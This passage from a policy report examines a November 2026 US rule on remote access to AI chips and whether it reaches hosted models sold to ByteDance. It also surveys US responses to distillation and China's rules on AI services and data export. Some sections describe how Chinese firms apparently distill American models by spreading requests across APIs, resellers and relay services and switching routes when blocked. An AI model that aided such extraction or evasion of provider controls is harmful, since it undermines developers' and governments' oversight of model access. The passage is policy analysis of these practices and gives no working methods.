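Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together towards the threshold if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The rule also applies if a data centre begins serving Chinese companies after its chips have arrived. Centres already serving Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

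Whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary is Chinese under this test, as it is under Anthropic's ownership rule, though OpenAI might accept it as a customer. Data centres must also investigate direct and indirect ownership, which goes well beyond the company website and email address that Microsoft once required of applicants for its OpenAI service.

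BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. Presumably, ByteDance could still rent chips to choose which videos TikTok shows people, but would need a licence to rent them to train a large successor to Doubao.

Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part of the rule if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Singapore. The rule is a bigger problem for local operators, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore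 studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it could end the region's data centre boom. Singapore's government was still assessing the effects.

The rule affected ByteDance almost at once. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that wanted to buy Nvidia chips. Aolani planned to install the chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*. Some of the bankers said the loan would not go ahead, but Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project while complying with the rule.

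News of ByteDance's talks with Microsoft came two days after BIS issued the rule. The talks probably began earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the rule doesn't cover hosted models. But if rented chips become scarce, ByteDance has more reason to buy access to hosted models, at least for work that doesn't require training its own.

### Does the rule cover hosted models?

The rule's summary refers to data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" but does not mention hosted models or APIs, so lawyers could read the rule as covering them or not.

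On a narrow reading, a GPT customer buys answers rather than computing power. It can't choose what program runs on Microsoft's chips, so it can't use them to train a model of its own design. BIS says that preventing such training is a main purpose of the new restriction. Wiley's alert also gives reason not to read the rule too broadly. It concludes that BIS has "materially" narrowed its earlier position on remote access but, on the face of the text, has not entirely overturned it.

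On a broad reading of the rule, the customer uses the chips every time it asks GPT a question. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. BIS says it wants to prevent the use of chips for running advanced models as well as training them, and Microsoft runs a model for ByteDance.

The difference could matter a great deal for Microsoft's largest customers. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $17 million a year. Suppose ByteDance spends $100 million a year on OpenAI's models and half of that pays for computing. It would then be using about three times the 760-chip threshold. The price and spending figures are invented, but they show that a large API customer could plausibly exceed the threshold.

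That use might be spread over many data centres, each below the limit. But Azure's global deployments can send a request to any region that runs the model, which would make it harder for Microsoft to argue that its sites are separate. Microsoft could instead process Chinese customers' requests in the United States. The rule's summary is about overseas data centres, so this would probably avoid the licence requirement, but it would not stop a customer from training a model on the answers.

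The narrow reading seems more natural because of BIS's history and because a rule meant to restrict API sales would probably mention them. But the words "indirect" and "running" give Microsoft a good reason to check with BIS before the February deadline. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the point in a later version of the rule.

Even under the broad reading, the rule would require a licence rather than impose an automatic ban. BIS might attach conditions to a licence, such as keeping logs or reporting suspicious use, but the rule's summary contains no requirement for providers of hosted models to look for distillation.

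Morrison Foerster warns that BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that relied on the old advisory opinions may therefore face questions about what they did before November.

### Commerce's interventions in mid-2026

The Trump administration had already shown that it could restrict hosted models without a general rule. Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI then held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models under pressure from officials, and for a time only government-vetted partners could use them. Fable 5 was back online in July, and OpenAI soon began releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

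Neither case was about sales to China or distillation, but Anthropic offers these models as hosted services without giving customers the weights. The Fable case therefore suggests that BIS's traditional position on remote software offers limited protection when the government considers a model dangerous. If Commerce could make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, it could presumably also try to stop Microsoft from selling a particular OpenAI model to ByteDance.

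Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the way the US government was using its powers. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he told Fortune in July, adding that businesses can't plan without rules. He thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable but wrong to use export-control law to do it.

Smith's complaint is fair, though he has a commercial interest in predictable rules because Microsoft sells these models and builds data centres to run them. Export regulations allow BIS to tell an individual company that it needs a licence without publishing a general rule, as it did with Nvidia over chips for China in 2022. The company's competitors and customers may then have to guess whether the same requirement applies to them.

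The November rule is better in this respect, since anyone can read it and comment on it. Its origin was unusual, though. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web of never having seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now requires agencies to use for AI.)

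### What Washington has proposed on distillation

The US government has repeatedly condemned distillation, but its main public statements since April 2026 have asked cloud providers to cooperate instead of imposing firm requirements on them.

| Document | What it would mean for a provider such as Microsoft | Does it bind the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, April 2026 | Exchange information on attacks and help to develop best practices | No |
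| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Consider the agencies' recommended defences | No |
| House committees' joint report, November 2026 | Share information on threats and strengthen defences, if Congress or agencies act on it | No |

In the April memorandum, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios promised that the government would tell American AI companies what it knew about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate their defences, according to *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. He also said the government would work with companies on best practices for finding and stopping such campaigns, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

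The most useful part of the memorandum for Microsoft may be the information the government shares. If the government told Microsoft that a particular customer was collecting answers to train a rival model, Microsoft would have some reason to investigate, even if its own monitoring had found nothing. The memorandum would help less if the government knew only about fake accounts and relay services.

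A House committee report published a week before the memorandum covered how China builds up its chip production and AI, legally and otherwise, and some of its findings concerned these hidden routes. The committee's investigators found that programmers had copied and modified two public collections of relay software about 11,000 times. Top sellers of access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao showed as many as 50,000 transactions. According to ASIS, the report listed Tencent among the major customers of services built on such software. Tencent also reportedly buys OpenAI's models legally through Azure, so legal access to one developer's models may not stop a company from seeking another's through a relay.

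The committee recommended higher civil and criminal penalties, arguing that companies tolerate the present consequences as part of doing business. Higher penalties would mainly affect those who extract a model's abilities and those who help them. They could make a Chinese company with assets in the United States more careful, but would not by themselves require Microsoft to examine its customers' traffic. Lawmakers have also introduced a bill on such extraction, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283).

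The September advisory is more directly relevant to Azure because it covers distillation through cloud providers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes companies that spread requests across developers' own APIs, cloud services and third-party resellers, and switch automatically when one route is blocked. It also calls distillation the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than the published evidence on distillation's benefits supports.

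### The joint report and the request to Microsoft

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published their joint report. It mainly concerned Chinese models in America, rather than American models in China. The investigation began in April and examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used openly available Chinese models. The companies used these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

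The committees also looked at how Chinese developers might have trained these models on American ones without permission, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Two of the report's five groups of recommendations concern this problem. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, one covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences, and the other is called "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

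Better information sharing could help Microsoft detect covert campaigns. Penalties would deter a distiller only if someone could prove what it had done, and proving this is the main difficulty when a customer buys openly. Neither measure would require the seller to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, as the November export rule does. The committees focused much of their attention on another remedy, American open models cheap enough to compete with Chinese ones.

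Two days earlier, the Select Committee on the CCP had asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing on its possible deal with ByteDance. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that a company with "crucial contracts with the Pentagon" should not sell ByteDance any AI tools. He said American technology companies "should not be playing both sides" of the AI race with China, according to the committee.

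Moolenaar does not want ByteDance to have the tools even for uses that Microsoft permits, so better monitoring would not resolve his objection. A request for a briefing cannot legally block or restrict the sale, but Microsoft's Pentagon contracts give Congress some influence over the company. Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly as of early December 2026.

### Why Chinese law treats companies and the public differently

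China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that uses generative AI only internally.

China's measures on generative AI wouldn't apply if Meituan's programmers used GPT to find errors in their code. But if Meituan built a public chatbot on GPT for people in Shanghai, it would be responsible for the chatbot's content, which must respect "core socialist values". If the chatbot could influence public opinion, it would also have to pass a security assessment, and Meituan would have to register its algorithm with the authorities. These duties give Chinese companies a strong reason to use domestic models for public services in China and keep GPT for internal work or products abroad.

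The measures may also explain Microsoft's decision to stop serving individuals. They define a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services, including through an API. Selling API access to any individual who signs up looks much more like serving the public than selling it to selected companies does. Microsoft did not say in its 2024 email which regulations it meant, so this is an inference.

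If a service from abroad breaks the measures, China's internet regulator can have other agencies take technical steps against it, such as blocking it. The Azure services that Microsoft runs outside China therefore still depend partly on the Chinese government's tolerance.

The measures also require developers to train models on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. A regulator could in principle apply these rules to a company that trained on GPT's answers in breach of its contract, but that seems unlikely while the Chinese government describes distillation as a neutral and common technique.

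### Sending prompts abroad

A request to GPT can carry personal data out of China. The company that sends the data must follow a procedure under the Personal Information Protection Law and rules that the internet regulator issued in March 2024. The procedure depends on how much personal data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Personal data sent abroad | What the company must do |
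|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, with nothing sensitive | No special procedure |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient, or obtain certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000 | Pass a government security assessment |

Sensitive data includes medical records, financial accounts and precise location. Stricter rules apply to operators of critical infrastructure, which can include financial companies, and to "important data", a category meant to protect national security and the economy. Exporting important data requires an assessment no matter how few people the data concerns.

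If Meituan sent GPT the complaints of two million customers in China, with their names and phone numbers, it would normally need to pass the assessment. It could avoid this by making the complaints anonymous first. Removing only the names might not be enough, because an address or an order number can still identify someone.

Serving customers abroad is simpler. If Meituan used GPT on a server in Singapore to answer customers in Brazil, the customers' data might never enter China. Even if the data passed through Beijing first, the 2024 rules would exempt it from these procedures as long as Meituan added no personal or important data from China. Chinese buyers can therefore use GPT more easily for their overseas business, which reportedly accounts for much of their Azure spending.

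These duties limit what customers send to Microsoft but not what they do with the replies. A company could send a million mathematics questions, which contain no personal data, and collect the answers for a training set without going through any of these procedures.

### Foreign clouds and relay services

China's rules on cloud operators help to explain why Microsoft serves GPT from abroad. The limit on foreign ownership led Microsoft to have 21Vianet run its data centres in China. In April 2024 the industry ministry began a pilot that lifted this limit for data centre services in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. If Microsoft qualified, it might be able to run a data centre in one of these places without a Chinese partner. But the Chinese authorities could still gain access to the machines, and American chips for them would still need a US licence, so the pilot alone is unlikely to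 lead Microsoft to put GPT's weights in China.

On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that relay services, which offer unofficial access to American models, could leak users' data, trade it illegally or send it abroad without authorisation. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry said some operators were legitimate but others lacked proper qualifications or stored data without adequate encryption. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

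Beijing and Washington have different reasons to dislike relays. American officials worry about what Chinese companies gain from the models, while the ministry warned about the information Chinese users enter. A company that buys from Microsoft under its own name avoids some of the ministry's concerns, because it knows who receives its prompts and has a contract that governs their storage. But the prompts still leave China, and if they contain personal data, China's data export rules apply to Azure as much as to a relay.
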